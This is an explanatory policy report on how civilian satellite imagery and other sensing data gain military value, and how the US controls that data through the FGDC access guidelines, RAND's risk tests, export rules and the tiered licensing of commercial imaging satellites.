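# Governing civilian sensing data with military value: lessons from satellite licensing, imagery restrictions and export controls

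## How civilian sensing data becomes military intelligence

Dual-use data is collected for civilian purposes but also has military or intelligence value. A satellite image that helps a farmer judge a wheat crop may also show a neighboring airfield. Temperature readings from an ocean float serve climate science and also help a navy predict how far sound will carry under water. Cars and survey drones record bridges, fences and gates as they navigate. The military value of such data does not depend on why it was collected. This makes rules hard to write, because a restriction strong enough to hinder an army usually also hinders civilian users such as farmers.

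Satellites have the longest history of control. The US government has operated spy satellites since the late 1950s, but private companies got permission to fly their own only in 1992, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Governments have since tried to keep opponents from using commercial images for military purposes by licensing satellite operators, withholding images of particular places, controlling exports and screening customers. AI has made the problem more pressing because software can search far more images for aircraft or ships than a staff of analysts could.

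### Detail and timing

Remote sensing means measuring the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly from satellites. In US law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) limits the term to instruments in orbit whose data an operator can turn into imagery of the Earth's surface. The rules don't cover cameras on drones or cars, whatever their resolution.

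Much of what an imaging satellite can contribute depends on its ground sample distance and its revisit time. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, so a smaller figure means more detail. Revisit time is the gap between chances to observe the same place. Satellites that capture more detail usually cover a narrower strip of ground, and companies have chosen different balances between detail and coverage. Planet Labs has about 200 satellites and photographs much of the Earth daily. Vantor, formerly Maxar, has 10 satellites that can resolve objects the size of a cutting board, return to high-priority spots 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. HawkEye 360's 30 satellites locate radio transmissions instead of taking pictures, and they pass over most places every hour or so. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that the commercial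 satellites together could image every spot on the planet every few hours. The difference between a day and an hour hardly matters for a bridge or a runway, but it may determine whether an image of a mobile missile launcher still shows where the launcher is.

The effect of ground sample distance is a matter of division. Take an aircraft 15 metres long, roughly the length of an F-16 fighter:

| Ground sample distance | Pixels along the aircraft | What an image of an airfield shows | What it leaves open |
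|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.5 | Runways and taxiways | Whether a bright spot on the apron is an aircraft |
| 3 m | 5 | Large hangars, and probably that something the size of an aircraft is parked there | Which type of fighter it is |
| 0.5 m | 30 | Wing and tail shape, often enough to name the type | Small fittings, markings, some decoys |

The gain is larger than the middle column shows, because finer resolution adds pixels along both length and width. A square drawn round the aircraft contains about 2 pixels at 10-metre resolution, 25 at 3 metres and 900 at half a metre.

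Image analysts grade images from 0 to 9 by the tasks each image supports. *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists, lists those tasks, with separate versions for different kinds of sensor. The grades follow ground resolved distance, the smallest gap at which an observer can tell two objects apart. This is coarser than ground sample distance because a gap needs more than one pixel to show, so pixel size does not convert exactly to a grade. An image with 3-metre pixels falls on grade 2 or 3. At grade 2 an analyst can detect large hangars, and at grade 3 can make out the wing shape of a large aircraft such as a Boeing 707. Making out an F-16's wing shape takes a resolved distance of 1.2 to 2.5 metres, and telling a single-tailed fighter from a twin-tailed one takes 0.75 to 1.2 metres. Half-metre pixels are about good enough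 for both. Making out the fittings on a fighter takes a resolved distance of 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

Large objects can be detected in much coarser images. An aircraft carrier about 330 metres long covers 33 pixels at 10 metres, more than the fighter covers at half a metre. One version of the scale puts detecting a carrier in open water, or a large clearing in dense forest, at grade 1, the lowest useful grade. *Towards True Multispectral Vision-Language Models for Earth Observation* (2026) presents LEO, a model trained on free 10-metre images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The paper describes such images as having limited military use because of their low resolution, although it also lists military use and espionage as possible misuses of the model. Its description of the images is fair for fighters on an apron but too broad for ships, new roads and freshly cleared ground.

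A sharp image is not always enough to identify an object. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed inflatable and wooden tanks as decoys, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers on runways. According to FAS, telling a tank from a three-dimensional decoy requires a resolved distance of 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

### Five stages from sensor to user

Civilian data passes through five stages on its way to military use: the sensor, the raw record, the labelled dataset, the trained model and the user. For example, a commercial satellite's photograph of an airfield, taken for a mapmaking company, can pass through all five. A rule could apply at each stage.

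The earliest control point is the licence to operate the sensor, because its conditions apply before the first image exists. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of a satellite sensing system is whoever has the final say over what its instruments collect, even if other companies own the spacecraft or the ground station. Operators need a licence from the Secretary of Commerce if they run the system within the United States, or if they are US persons running it elsewhere. A state can also control the export of the sensor.

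The satellite then sends the raw data to the ground. The company corrects distortions, lines the image up with features on the ground and calibrates its colours. US law calls both the raw data and the corrected image "unenhanced data". The term excludes conclusions and calculations derived from the data, and any combination of the data with other data. At this stage, a government can order the company to temporarily withhold images of an area, the company can choose to withhold them itself, and export law can require a licence before the file goes abroad.

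Satellite images are of little use for AI until people have labelled what they show. At the third stage, people outline each aircraft and name its type across thousands of images, producing a labelled dataset. Working at the French company Preligens, Imbert, Dashyan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving performance of aircraft detection in satellite imagery*, explained that a good detector needs a large amount of labelled data and that good labels need military experts. To use the experts' time better, their method first sends them images that differ from one another and images on which the current model is unsure. It performed as well as or better than other selection methods. In their account, expertise was scarce, while the satellite industry already supplied plenty of sharp images. Civilian labels are easier to obtain. Kruitwagen (2021), in *DeepSentinel*, turned freely available Sentinel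 images into a corpus for classifying land cover and published all the data and code. The control point at this stage is the decision to release, restrict or withhold a dataset.

A rule that mentions only unenhanced data covers an image of an airfield but not the products of analysing it, such as outlines drawn around the aircraft, a model trained on those outlines, or the finding that a squadron has left.

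Training turns the dataset into a model, a file of numerical weights that a user can run without the original images. Its makers can refuse to publish it or attach conditions to its use, and a state can control its export as software. Two recent geospatial foundation models, which are general models trained on large amounts of Earth observation data and then adapted to particular tasks, were released on different terms. The licence for *OlmoEarth* (2025) lets anyone use, change and share the weights, data and code, but restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry uses. *TESSERA v2* (2026) releases its model under CC0, a waiver that sets no conditions on use, while acknowledging that the model could in principle support surveillance. The OlmoEarth restriction will deter a defence contractor with lawyers, but the licensor is unlikely to find out if an army downloads the weights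 and runs them on its own computers.

In the last stage, the user runs the model on a new image and acts on the result. Sellers can check who is buying and for what purpose, and contracts can limit who else may see the result. Civilian and military uses visibly diverge at this stage, since an airport planner and an air force may use the same file and the same model. The air force produces geospatial intelligence, which the U.S. Code defines as the analysis of imagery and other geospatial information to describe physical features and activities on the Earth. The definition applies regardless of who collected the data or why.

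The stages also differ in how many people a rule would have to reach. There are only a few satellite operators, and they can lose their licences if they break the rules, but a restriction on them affects every customer. Checking users individually is slow because there are many of them, most of them harmless, and it fails altogether once the data is free to download.

### What AI changes

Without AI, an analyst searches each image for aircraft and counts them. A detection model finds the aircraft and lists their positions, with a label for each. Older detectors needed a new set of expert labels for every new target, but foundation models reduce this need. *Survey of Multimodal Geospatial Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they learn from unlabelled images. In one method, developers hide parts of an image and train the model to fill them in. In another, the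 model learns to give similar descriptions to matching views, such as radar and optical images of the same place, and different descriptions to views that do not match. A small number of labelled examples can then be enough to adapt the model to a task. The survey lists geospatial intelligence among the applications, alongside crop monitoring and disaster response.

The developers of *TESSERA v2* tested it on 14 datasets that they had not consulted while building it, and trained the final classifier on 1%, 30% or 100% of the available labels. The model outperformed its competitors on most datasets at every level, and by the widest margin at 1%. The tasks were all civilian and covered tree species, crops, population, road density and lights at night. None involved a weapon or a base, so the result does not show that the model would find one. But it suggests that a shortage of military labels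 offers less protection against military use than it did when Imbert and colleagues were rationing their experts' time.

The same model can make a whole archive searchable. It condenses a year of observations of each 10-metre patch of ground into a fingerprint of 128 numbers. Someone who knows one site of interest can then look for patches with similar fingerprints without opening the images. Because each fingerprint covers a year, it can also reflect seasonal changes that no single 10-metre image would show. One year of fingerprints for all the world's land takes up about 178 tebibytes. A shortened version with 16 numbers per patch takes up about 22 tebibytes and keeps roughly 92% of the full version's score on a separate set of 15 tasks, which the developers had used while designing the model.

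Training the first model takes most of the computing power. The developers used 512 graphics processors to train a model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), then trained much smaller models to imitate it. The largest of these, with 44 million parameters, scored 0.593 on the same 15 design-stage tasks, close to the large model's 0.608. A 44-million-parameter model trained directly on the satellite data scored only 0.527. Restricting the large model would therefore have had some effect even though the images were public, but it is too late now that the model is also free to download.

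Software built for a civilian task can also serve a military or police one with little change. *National Security Space*, an August 2026 audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a commercial algorithm that detects where tree cover has been lost. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US armed forces and intelligence services, successfully tested it for detecting illicit airstrips.

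Images reveal even more when combined with the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Most large ships and airliners transmit their identity and position, and anyone with a receiver can collect these messages. Software can compare the broadcast positions with the ships in an image and pick out those that aren't transmitting. Crews with something to hide switch the transmitter off or fake their position, but they still need radar to navigate. Scientific American describes how HawkEye 360's satellites detect those radar signals and locate their source, after which an imaging satellite may confirm which ship it is. Combining data that are harmless alone into something sensitive is called aggregation. It is hard to control with rules that apply to one file at a time, because no single file contains the result.

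Until recently, analyzing Earth observation data required a specialist who knew which data to fetch and which program to run on it. *EO-Gym* (2026) introduces an environment, built from public datasets, for training and testing AI agents that do both over many steps. The paper also releases a 4-billion-parameter model and notes that Earth observation tools can be dual-use.

### How armed forces obtain civilian data

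The simplest source is an open archive. The US government's Landsat satellites have recorded the land surface since 1972, and the European Union's Copernicus programme publishes the images from its Sentinel satellites. Both programmes give their data away, and an army can download the images without signing a contract or giving a reason. The U.S. Code sets an aim that new Landsat data be consistent enough with the old to allow comparisons and reveal regional and global change. Scientists need that consistency to track a retreating glacier, and an analyst can use it equally well to track the growth of a naval base.

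The United States is a large buyer of commercial satellite imagery. In May 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, announced its largest commercial imagery contracts up to that time, with BlackSky, Maxar and Planet. The NRO (2022) valued them at billions of dollars over a decade; GAO puts the value at $4 billion, over five years with five one-year options. The NRO expected the contracts to serve half a million users in intelligence, defence and civil agencies. They also provide for satellites to send images directly to military ground terminals in the field, which shortens the wait.

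The audit also gives yearly sums, which are rarely public because the agency's budget is classified. From fiscal year 2021 to 2025, the money available for imagery under these contracts averaged $200 million to $300 million a year and peaked at $438 million. Radar images and radio detections were still at the trial stage. The money available for radar images averaged at most $50 million a year and peaked at $119 million, while the money for radio detections averaged at most $20 million and peaked at $55 million.

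The United States uses commercial satellite images for routine work, which frees its own spy satellites for harder targets. The images are also unclassified, so it can show them to allies. The National Reconnaissance Office has bought images of Chinese aircraft carriers at the Sanya naval base that show ships' types and movements. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) also buys finished analysis, such as estimates of a country's oil stocks.

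Smaller units buy through an online marketplace with 319 vendors. Between January 2023 and September 2025, the Space Force's Joint Commercial Operations Cell made 590 purchases there for a total of $76.8 million, and 87% of them were for less than $250,000. One product of this kind helped US Southern Command find possible secret airstrips in Ecuador in December 2024. The command's analysts did not have to handle the raw images, because vendors usually deliver a document with pictures and conclusions. Much of what armed forces buy is therefore no longer unenhanced data when it reaches them.

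GAO explains that the Department of Defense generally buys a non-exclusive licence to use the data. The price rises with the number of people, agencies or countries allowed to see the data, and the vendor can still sell it to others, who may include private companies and states that are adversaries of the United States. In February 2026 one US company temporarily stopped customers from ordering images of the Middle East to protect US forces. Within the military, a Space Force data and AI official worried about training an AI agent on data that might become unavailable when a contract ended. The purchasing cell replied that an agency keeps access to data it has already bought and has rights to.

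Research partnerships give armed forces methods and skilled people. *FlightScope* (El Ghazouali, Venturini and colleagues, 2024) compares algorithms that detect aircraft in satellite images. Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, worked on it with two universities of applied sciences and a private AI laboratory. Because the paper is published, a foreign air force can read it as easily as the Swiss one can. Neither a satellite operator's licence nor a ban on particular images would have applied to the comparison.

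## Deciding whether a dataset needs control

Armed forces could use almost any civilian data, but most of it would help them so little that restricting it would do the public more harm than good. Whoever holds a dataset therefore has to decide whether it needs a control before choosing one. US agencies had to do this quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials removed maps and databases from public websites with little guidance on which were dangerous. Researchers then proposed three tests: whether the data would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and whether the public would lose more from a restriction than it gained in security.

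### RAND's survey of federal data

The tests come from *Mapping the Risks* (2004), which John Baker and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, wrote for the NGA. To work out what attackers need to know, part of the team imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, and estimated the damage. The team found that information for choosing and locating a target is abundant, and often available in a road map or phone book. They also found that public sources rarely contain the details needed to plan an attack, such as where a plant's control room is and how its security works.

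The rest of the team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies, that gave geospatial information to the public. From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details of important sites. The data specialists first judged on their own which datasets might matter to an attacker, then rated them all again with the targeting specialists. They also rated how easily an attacker could find a substitute for each dataset, using a sample of more than 300 non-federal sources.

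| Rating | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Useful to an attacker, who could still manage without it | 36 | 5.7% |
| Useful and hard to replace | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The number of datasets fell most when people who understood attacks joined people who understood data. Most of the 36 useful datasets gave a site's location, which an attacker can usually find elsewhere, so few of them passed the next test.

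One of the team's case studies was Houchin, an oil platform off the coast of California. A federal web page gave its picture, position, water depth and output. The researchers found the picture, position and depth on the county's website, and the output in a private research company's publication. Nautical charts also gave the position, because they have to show the platform so that ships can avoid it. A scuba-diving magazine described the swimming conditions around the platform, and a geologists' tour group had posted more detailed photographs. The magazine's description and the group's photographs were both potentially more useful to an attacker than the federal page.

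RAND also found that agencies had taken 39 datasets offline since September 2001. These included all four that were rated useful and hard to replace, but the other 35 scored lower, so by these ratings about nine in ten of the withdrawals had little security value. The ratings were rough, and the researchers could not examine two of the top four datasets because agencies had already put them behind passwords.

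The sample leaned towards sensitive data, so the share of all federal data that is useful and hard to replace is probably below 0.6%. That figure does not apply to satellite images of foreign bases. RAND mainly considered terrorist attacks on sites in the United States, where attackers can often drive past a target and look at it. An army cannot inspect an enemy air base from the road, so it has fewer substitutes for satellite images.

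RAND had no comparable numbers for the third test, public benefit. It listed eight kinds of benefit, including public safety, scientific research and the legal right of residents to know about chemicals stored nearby, but found almost no research that put a value on them. The closest evidence came from 62 federal mapping software projects from the early 1990s, where the benefits were 1.2 to 5.6 times the costs, counting only savings on work that agencies were already doing.

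An invented example shows how the three tests interact. Suppose that withholding a dataset would cut the chance of an attack by one in 10,000 if the attacker had no other source, and that the attack would do $1 billion of damage. Withholding the data is then worth $100,000. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding a substitute, withholding it is worth only $10,000. If civilian users gain $50,000 from the data, the holder should withhold it in the first case and publish it in the second, even though the data is the same in both.

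### The 2005 decision sequence

The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) arrange the tests into 14 steps. The committee, which coordinates mapping data across US federal agencies, wrote them for any organisation that produces such data and worries about publishing it. They are advice and create no new legal powers. The *FGDC Guidelines* page on the committee's website lists them among its guidelines for federal agencies.

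An organisation first asks whether it made the data. If someone else did, it follows the maker's instructions and stops there. Otherwise it starts a written record of its reasoning and applies the three tests in order.

- **Usefulness.** Would the data help someone choose a specific target, or plan and carry out an attack? The existence of a facility and its general layout do not count as sensitive. The committee was concerned with specific and timely details, such as when guards change shift or which valve on a pipeline has no protection. What a file records about a place is often more sensitive than the coordinates.
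- **Uniqueness.** Could an attacker observe the same information directly or find it in open sources? The test applies to the information and not to the file. An agency may have the only digital map of police stations, but anyone can look them up in a phone directory.
- **Net benefit.** Would publication make an attack significantly more likely, easier or more damaging, and would that outweigh what the public gains?

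The organisation publishes the data unless all three answers favour protection, so whoever wants a restriction must justify it. If all three do, the organisation considers whether a changed version would still serve the public. It can blur part of an image, reduce its resolution, delete a column of names or replace exact points with larger areas. It then repeats all the tests on the changed version. The committee forbids adding false information and warns that a visibly blurred patch may draw attention to the place it is meant to hide.

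Restricting access is the last step, taken only if changing the data will not work or the organisation lacks the authority to change it. The organisation must also have the authority to restrict the data, or get permission from someone who does. Some agencies have a legal duty to publish, so they may consider data dangerous but have no power to withhold it.

The preference for changing data makes sense because the sensitive part is often small. In one of the committee's examples, a public file lists the hazardous chemicals at storage sites together with the home addresses of security staff. Neighbours need to know about the chemicals but have no use for the addresses. It is harder to decide whether to publish the quantities, because an attacker would rather hit a site with 50,000 pounds of a chemical than one with 20 pounds, and a family choosing a house cares about the same difference. The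 committee asks whether residents need to know the exact amount or only that the chemical is there, and leaves the answer to the agency.

The answers also depend on who gives them. The committee warns that law enforcement and emergency officials may overestimate the risk and may not know how much is already public, so the organisation should brief them first and make the final decision itself. RAND had found the same divide inside agencies. Most data specialists wanted to publish unless there was a clear danger, but many security managers worried about how publication would look and wanted to restrict as much as possible, even when this did not improve security.

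### What the public loses

The US government makes its general case for openness in *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB argues that public data makes government more accountable and supports research, business and better decisions. RAND cites a 1998 estimate that geographic information plays a role in about half of US economic activity. This is a reason to be careful about restricting such data, but the estimate does not measure the value of any one dataset.

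The losses are easier to see when a dataset disappears. Until August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran HIFLD Open, a public collection of more than 500 map layers showing infrastructure and services across the United States. According to Project Geospatial's *The Phoenix Project*, the department closed it because hosting it was no longer a priority for its mission. Although the closure was not a security measure, its effects resemble those of one. NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025), a briefing for emergency mapping staff, describes how New Orleans had used the collection to find hospitals, dialysis centres and refineries across parish boundaries. Some layers moved to a restricted collection open only to people with a federal sponsor and an approved agreement. Oregon's emergency managers had to check the layers one by one, look for other sources and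 save copies of layers that were being removed.

Someone planning an attack would have lost much less. Most layers were still available from the agencies that had made them, and Data Rescue Project's *HIFLD OPEN GIS Data Index and Crosswalk* records that volunteers had archived more than 400 datasets before the closure. DHS also published a list of links to current copies. Withdrawing data after years of publication harms users who need one reliable, up-to-date source, while an attacker can often make do with an old copy. A holder who thinks a dataset may be dangerous therefore has good reason to run the tests before the first release.

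### Foreign availability

Foreign availability means that buyers can get comparable data from suppliers outside the controlling state's reach. It is narrower than the uniqueness test. If the three companies that sell sharp images of an air base are all American, the images are not unique, but the US government can still restrict them by giving all three companies the same order. One equally good foreign supplier would defeat that order unless its government cooperated.

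Such cooperation worked in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Brad Townsend, a US Army officer, recounts in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021) how the United Nations banned sales of satellite images to Iraq at the United States' urging. The only commercial images from outside the US came from France's SPOT satellite, at a resolution of 10 metres. SPOT also stopped selling to the media so that Iraq could not get the images from the news. Townsend credits the embargo with letting US forces outflank and surprise the Iraqi army.

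Sentinel-2 images of the same resolution are now free. They can still show large movements of troops and vehicles across open desert, but restricting one supplier would no longer stop anyone from getting them. Townsend doubts that the United States could repeat the embargo, because suppliers in many countries, including China, now sell images. For the same reason, US satellite licensing rules place fewer conditions on systems that foreign suppliers can match.

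A finding of foreign availability depends on what counts as comparable. A foreign image that arrives three days late may be no substitute if the target moves. Price also matters because an armed group may be unable to afford what a state can buy. The finding should therefore specify the buyer and the use, and someone should recheck it as suppliers change.

### Aggregation

The steps so far assess one dataset at a time, so they are unreliable when the danger comes from combining data. US data policy calls this the "mosaic effect", a term that OMB's *M-13-13* applies to both privacy and security risks. *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire* (Hannemann, 2026) explains that agencies must still consider the effect under OMB's 2025 guidance.

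GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on an aircraft carrier planned from public information. A news article announces the ship's deployment and the number of people aboard. Navy press releases confirm when it reaches and leaves its scheduled ports. Tracking websites and online forums post its coordinates, and sailors' relatives share photographs from the quayside. Someone who combined these could project the carrier's route and attack it with drones, or sabotage it in port. GAO's investigators found material of each kind online, and defence officials called the scenario realistic and plausible, but GAO did not test how accurately anyone could predict the route.

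Each contributor to this picture could follow the 2005 guidelines honestly and decide to publish. A relative's photograph alone would not help anyone plan an attack, and a port call is visible to everyone in the port. Checking combinations by hand is impractical because RAND's 629 datasets form 197,506 pairs and more than 41 million groups of three, not counting sources outside the government. Whether a combination is dangerous can also change whenever someone publishes something new, and the holder of an older dataset cannot recall it.

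RAND did not study the effect of combining data from different sources, though it acknowledged that an attacker might gain from doing so. This is a serious gap, because some of the higher-rated sources were already combinations. About 40% of the 70 datasets that RAND rated at least slightly significant were online tools for comparing sites, many of which combined several kinds of information. The Federal Geographic Data Committee also recognised the problem, calling derived data a special challenge. It advised anyone who combines datasets to test the result separately and consult the makers of any sensitive source.

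A more practical approach is to look for the piece of information that an attacker would find hardest to replace. In GAO's example, the Navy can delay its own press releases but has little control over tracking websites and relatives. If every piece is easy to replace, withholding one achieves almost nothing, even if the combined information is dangerous. It is then easier to change the ship's behaviour than the data, for instance by sailing at a different time from the one announced.

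### How AI changes the answers

AI makes some data more useful to an attacker and some of it less unique, which push the decision in opposite directions.

AI makes data more useful by reducing the work needed to combine sources. Matching press releases, photographs and coordinates for one ship might take an analyst days, and few attackers could do it for a whole fleet. Software can repeat the process for every ship with little extra effort. GAO expects AI to make such profiling faster and more accurate but gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown.

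AI can also give value to records that no human would read. A developer can use 50,000 old photographs of parked aircraft to train a detector that finds aircraft in new images, though nobody planning an attack would look through them, because the aircraft have since moved. The 2005 guidelines put most weight on recent details about particular places. The committee warned that old or inaccurate data can sometimes be good enough for an attacker, but it was considering attacks on the places the data describe, whereas a training set can also help with attacks on places that do not appear in it.

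On the other hand, AI can make information easier to replace. RAND gave a middling score for substitutes when an attacker could work out the information from other sources only through extensive analysis. If a model can do that analysis, the substitute becomes easy to get, which weakens the case for a restriction. A list of remote airstrips that experts compiled by hand deserves less protection once anyone can produce a similar list from free images.

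The strongest candidates for control are therefore records that a model needs and cannot easily recreate, such as expert labels or logs of real military operations. Even labels may be losing some of their value, since the *TESSERA v2* results on civilian tasks suggest that a general model can work with few of them. Repeating RAND's ratings with two teams, only one of them using AI tools, and counting how many datasets' ratings change could measure this shift.

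### Two datasets compared

The holders of two hypothetical datasets want to publish them so that others can train AI models. The first dataset covers a whole country in 10-metre Sentinel-2 images, with each patch labelled as forest, crops, water or buildings. The second contains half-metre commercial images of airfields around the world, all at least two years old, in which military experts have outlined every aircraft and named its type.

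| Question | Land cover, 10 m | Labelled airfields, 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Did the holder make it? | Only the labels; the images are free to reuse | Only the labels; the satellite company must agree to release the images |
| Is it useful to an attacker? | Slightly | Yes, if training a detector counts |
| Is it unique? | No | The images are not; the labels may be |
| Do the security costs outweigh the benefits? | No need to ask | Open to dispute |
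| Would a changed version do? | No need to ask | Yes, for some users |
| Likely result | Publish | Publish a changed version and consider restricting the original |

Assessors may disagree about the military value of the land-cover dataset and still reach the same decision. One may say that the images show too little to matter, while another may cite the Gulf War embargo as evidence that they are useful. Both would publish, because anyone can download the same images and a competent student could produce similar labels. The decision would change only if the holder had added something unusual, such as a label for military land based on site visits. The holder could then delete that label and publish the rest.

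For the airfield images, the first disagreement is about usefulness. An assessor who considers training has the better case for calling them useful. People label thousands of aircraft to train detectors, so that use is foreseeable, and it matters little that the images are two years old if the same types of aircraft are still flying. A literal reading of the 2005 guidelines favours publishing, because the layout of an airfield is not sensitive and the aircraft have long since moved.

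The assessors may also have different adversaries in mind. A major power has its own satellites and experts, so the dataset would save it some time but give it nothing new. A small state or an armed group may have neither, so it could find the labels hard to replace. But it would also need recent, high-resolution images to run the detector on. If only a few companies can supply those, checking who buys them may do more good than withholding the training data.

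Weighing harm against benefit is harder still, because the same image can cause both. On 8 January 2020 Iranian missiles struck al-Asad air base in Iraq, where US troops were stationed. Images from Planet, a US satellite company, appeared in the news the same day. Townsend points out that Iran could use them to see where its missiles had landed and correct its aim. The public could also see that the damage was limited, which calmed speculation about a wider war. He concludes that, in hindsight, the release did no harm, since Iran did not strike again. But nobody could have been sure of that on the morning of the attack, and the holder has to decide whether to publish based on what it knows at the time.

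Labelled images of airfields also have civilian users. Researchers need common images to compare detection methods, and journalists could use a detector to check what governments claim about their air forces. A less detailed version may be enough for some of them. At 3-metre resolution, users could still count large aircraft and measure how busy an airport is, but not tell one type of fighter from another. Keeping the sharp images and merging the labels into "airliner" and "other" would protect less, because a user with a good general model could restore the types with a few new labels.

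The holder can release the coarse version first and see who still asks for the detailed one. This keeps open the option of releasing the original later, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. The delay hinders researchers who need the detail, and an assessor who thinks similar labels will soon be public anyway could reasonably decide against it.

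## Licensing the operators of imaging satellites

A government can control a commercial imaging satellite more easily than its images, because a single company operates the satellite and needs permission to do so. In the United States, Part 960 of the federal commerce regulations governs these licences, and how strict they can be depends largely on whether comparable data is available abroad. If a foreign company already sells it, the American operator gets a licence with few conditions, no matter how useful its images might be to an enemy. Germany also licenses operators, but it requires sellers to check individual sales too.

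### Applying for a US licence

Most licensees are companies, but 21 of the 75 in 2024 were academic, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). A foreign company also needs a US licence if it operates its satellites from the United States. Instruments that a spacecraft uses only to navigate, such as star trackers, do not need a licence.

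The applicant describes the sensor, the finest detail it can record, how much ground it can cover in an hour, the planned orbits and the location of every ground station. A company without majority US ownership must also list every foreign owner of 10% or more. The application goes to a licensing office in the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Payload's *The Future of CRSRA With Its New Director* (2024) reported that the office had four staff responsible for 99 licences and 1,386 satellites.

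The Code of Federal Regulations sets a deadline for each step:

1. Within 7 days of receiving the application, Commerce decides whether it is complete, after consulting the Departments of Defense and State.
2. Within another 7 days, Commerce assigns the system to one of three tiers.
3. If the system falls in Tier 3, the strictest, Defense and State have 21 days to propose extra conditions.
4. Within 60 days of accepting the application as complete, Commerce grants or refuses the licence.

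Commerce must presume that an applicant will obey the rules, and can refuse a licence only if it has specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break them. If Commerce has not answered within 60 days, the applicant can ask for the licence, and Commerce has three days to grant it unless both sides agree on more time. Disputes are therefore mostly about the conditions of a licence rather than whether to issue one.

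Commerce now decides on license applications well before its 60-day deadline. The average decision time fell from 48 days in 2020 to 14 in 2023, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). The Commercial Space Federation (2025), an industry group, put it at 12 days. But the 60 days begin only when Commerce accepts the application as complete, and companies told the office that the informal consultation beforehand was opaque and unpredictable in length. An applicant's total wait may therefore be much longer than these averages.

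Commerce signs the licence, but other departments decide much of its content. The Secretary of Defense determines which conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State determines which ones foreign policy and international obligations require. The Director of National Intelligence, representing the intelligence agencies, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise them. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to three committees of increasingly senior officials in turn, then to the secretaries and finally to the President. Each committee's chair prepares a draft licence, which must contain the conditions that Defense or State has called for.

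The rule requires Commerce to write the least restrictive conditions it can. It lists questions to consider, such as whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether the government could deal with it in some other way. However, Commerce must accept Defense's or State's answers unless it takes the dispute to the committees. An applicant can appeal a factual error or an arbitrary decision, unless the decision involves military or foreign affairs. A company that thinks Defense has exaggerated a risk therefore has few ways to prove it.

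### What changed in 2020

The rule that applied from 2006 to 2020 put most of the burden of protecting secrets on operators. Officials from several agencies agreed on each licence's conditions in private, without public comment, and the conditions were generally permanent. This worked while American companies had few competitors. In 2006 there were 25 US licences and about 29 foreign systems. Over the next 14 years, foreign operators launched or planned over 250 more systems.

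In the explanation published with the 2020 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce cited radar satellites as an example of how the old approach had failed. A synthetic aperture radar makes images from the echoes of its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. US licences did not allow radar images finer than 0.5 metres, but some foreign companies sold them at 0.24 metres, so the limit no longer kept such images off the market. Commerce added that if it eased each limit only after a foreign company had passed it, American companies could at best be "tied for first place".

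Commerce had first proposed, in a 2019 draft, to sort satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups using published technical criteria. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. Several companies and the department's advisory committee suggested sorting systems by whether comparable data was already available, and Commerce adopted the idea. It also dropped most permanent conditions and gave the remaining special conditions an expiry date. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, told Breaking Defense that much of the burden had moved from companies to the national security agencies (*Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats*, 2020).

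As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to Part 960 since May 2020, and applicants still followed the rule under the Office of Space Commerce's *CRSRA Application Guide* (2026). In June 2025 NOAA (2025) sought approval to revise the paperwork but not the rule. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce proposed a voluntary certificate for new kinds of space activity. The certificate would not replace remote sensing licences, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Department of Commerce Proposes Space Commerce Certification Process* (2026).

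Congress has considered making licensing more transparent. *H. R. 1325* (2025), which the House of Representatives passed in March 2025, would revive a lapsed annual report to Congress. The report would list applications and licences by tier and give the reason for each tier decision.

### The three tiers

Commerce asks whether a system can collect unenhanced data "substantially the same" as data that is already available, and if so, who supplies it. Data is substantially the same if it is a market substitute, taking into account resolution, the number of colour bands, how often the satellite returns, the time of day and other technical factors. It is available if someone other than a government can obtain it "readily and consistently". The test is based on what the system can collect, so an operator cannot get a lower tier by promising to sell only blurred images.

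| Tier | Who already supplies comparable data | Conditions | Licences, autumn 2021 | Licences, mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier that Commerce does not license, such as a foreign company | Standard conditions | 61 | 74 |
| 2 | Only operators that Commerce licenses | Standard conditions, limited-operations directives, limits on imaging other spacecraft | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | All Tier 2 conditions, and any temporary ones | 24 | 22 |

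The licence counts come from NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) and NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023).

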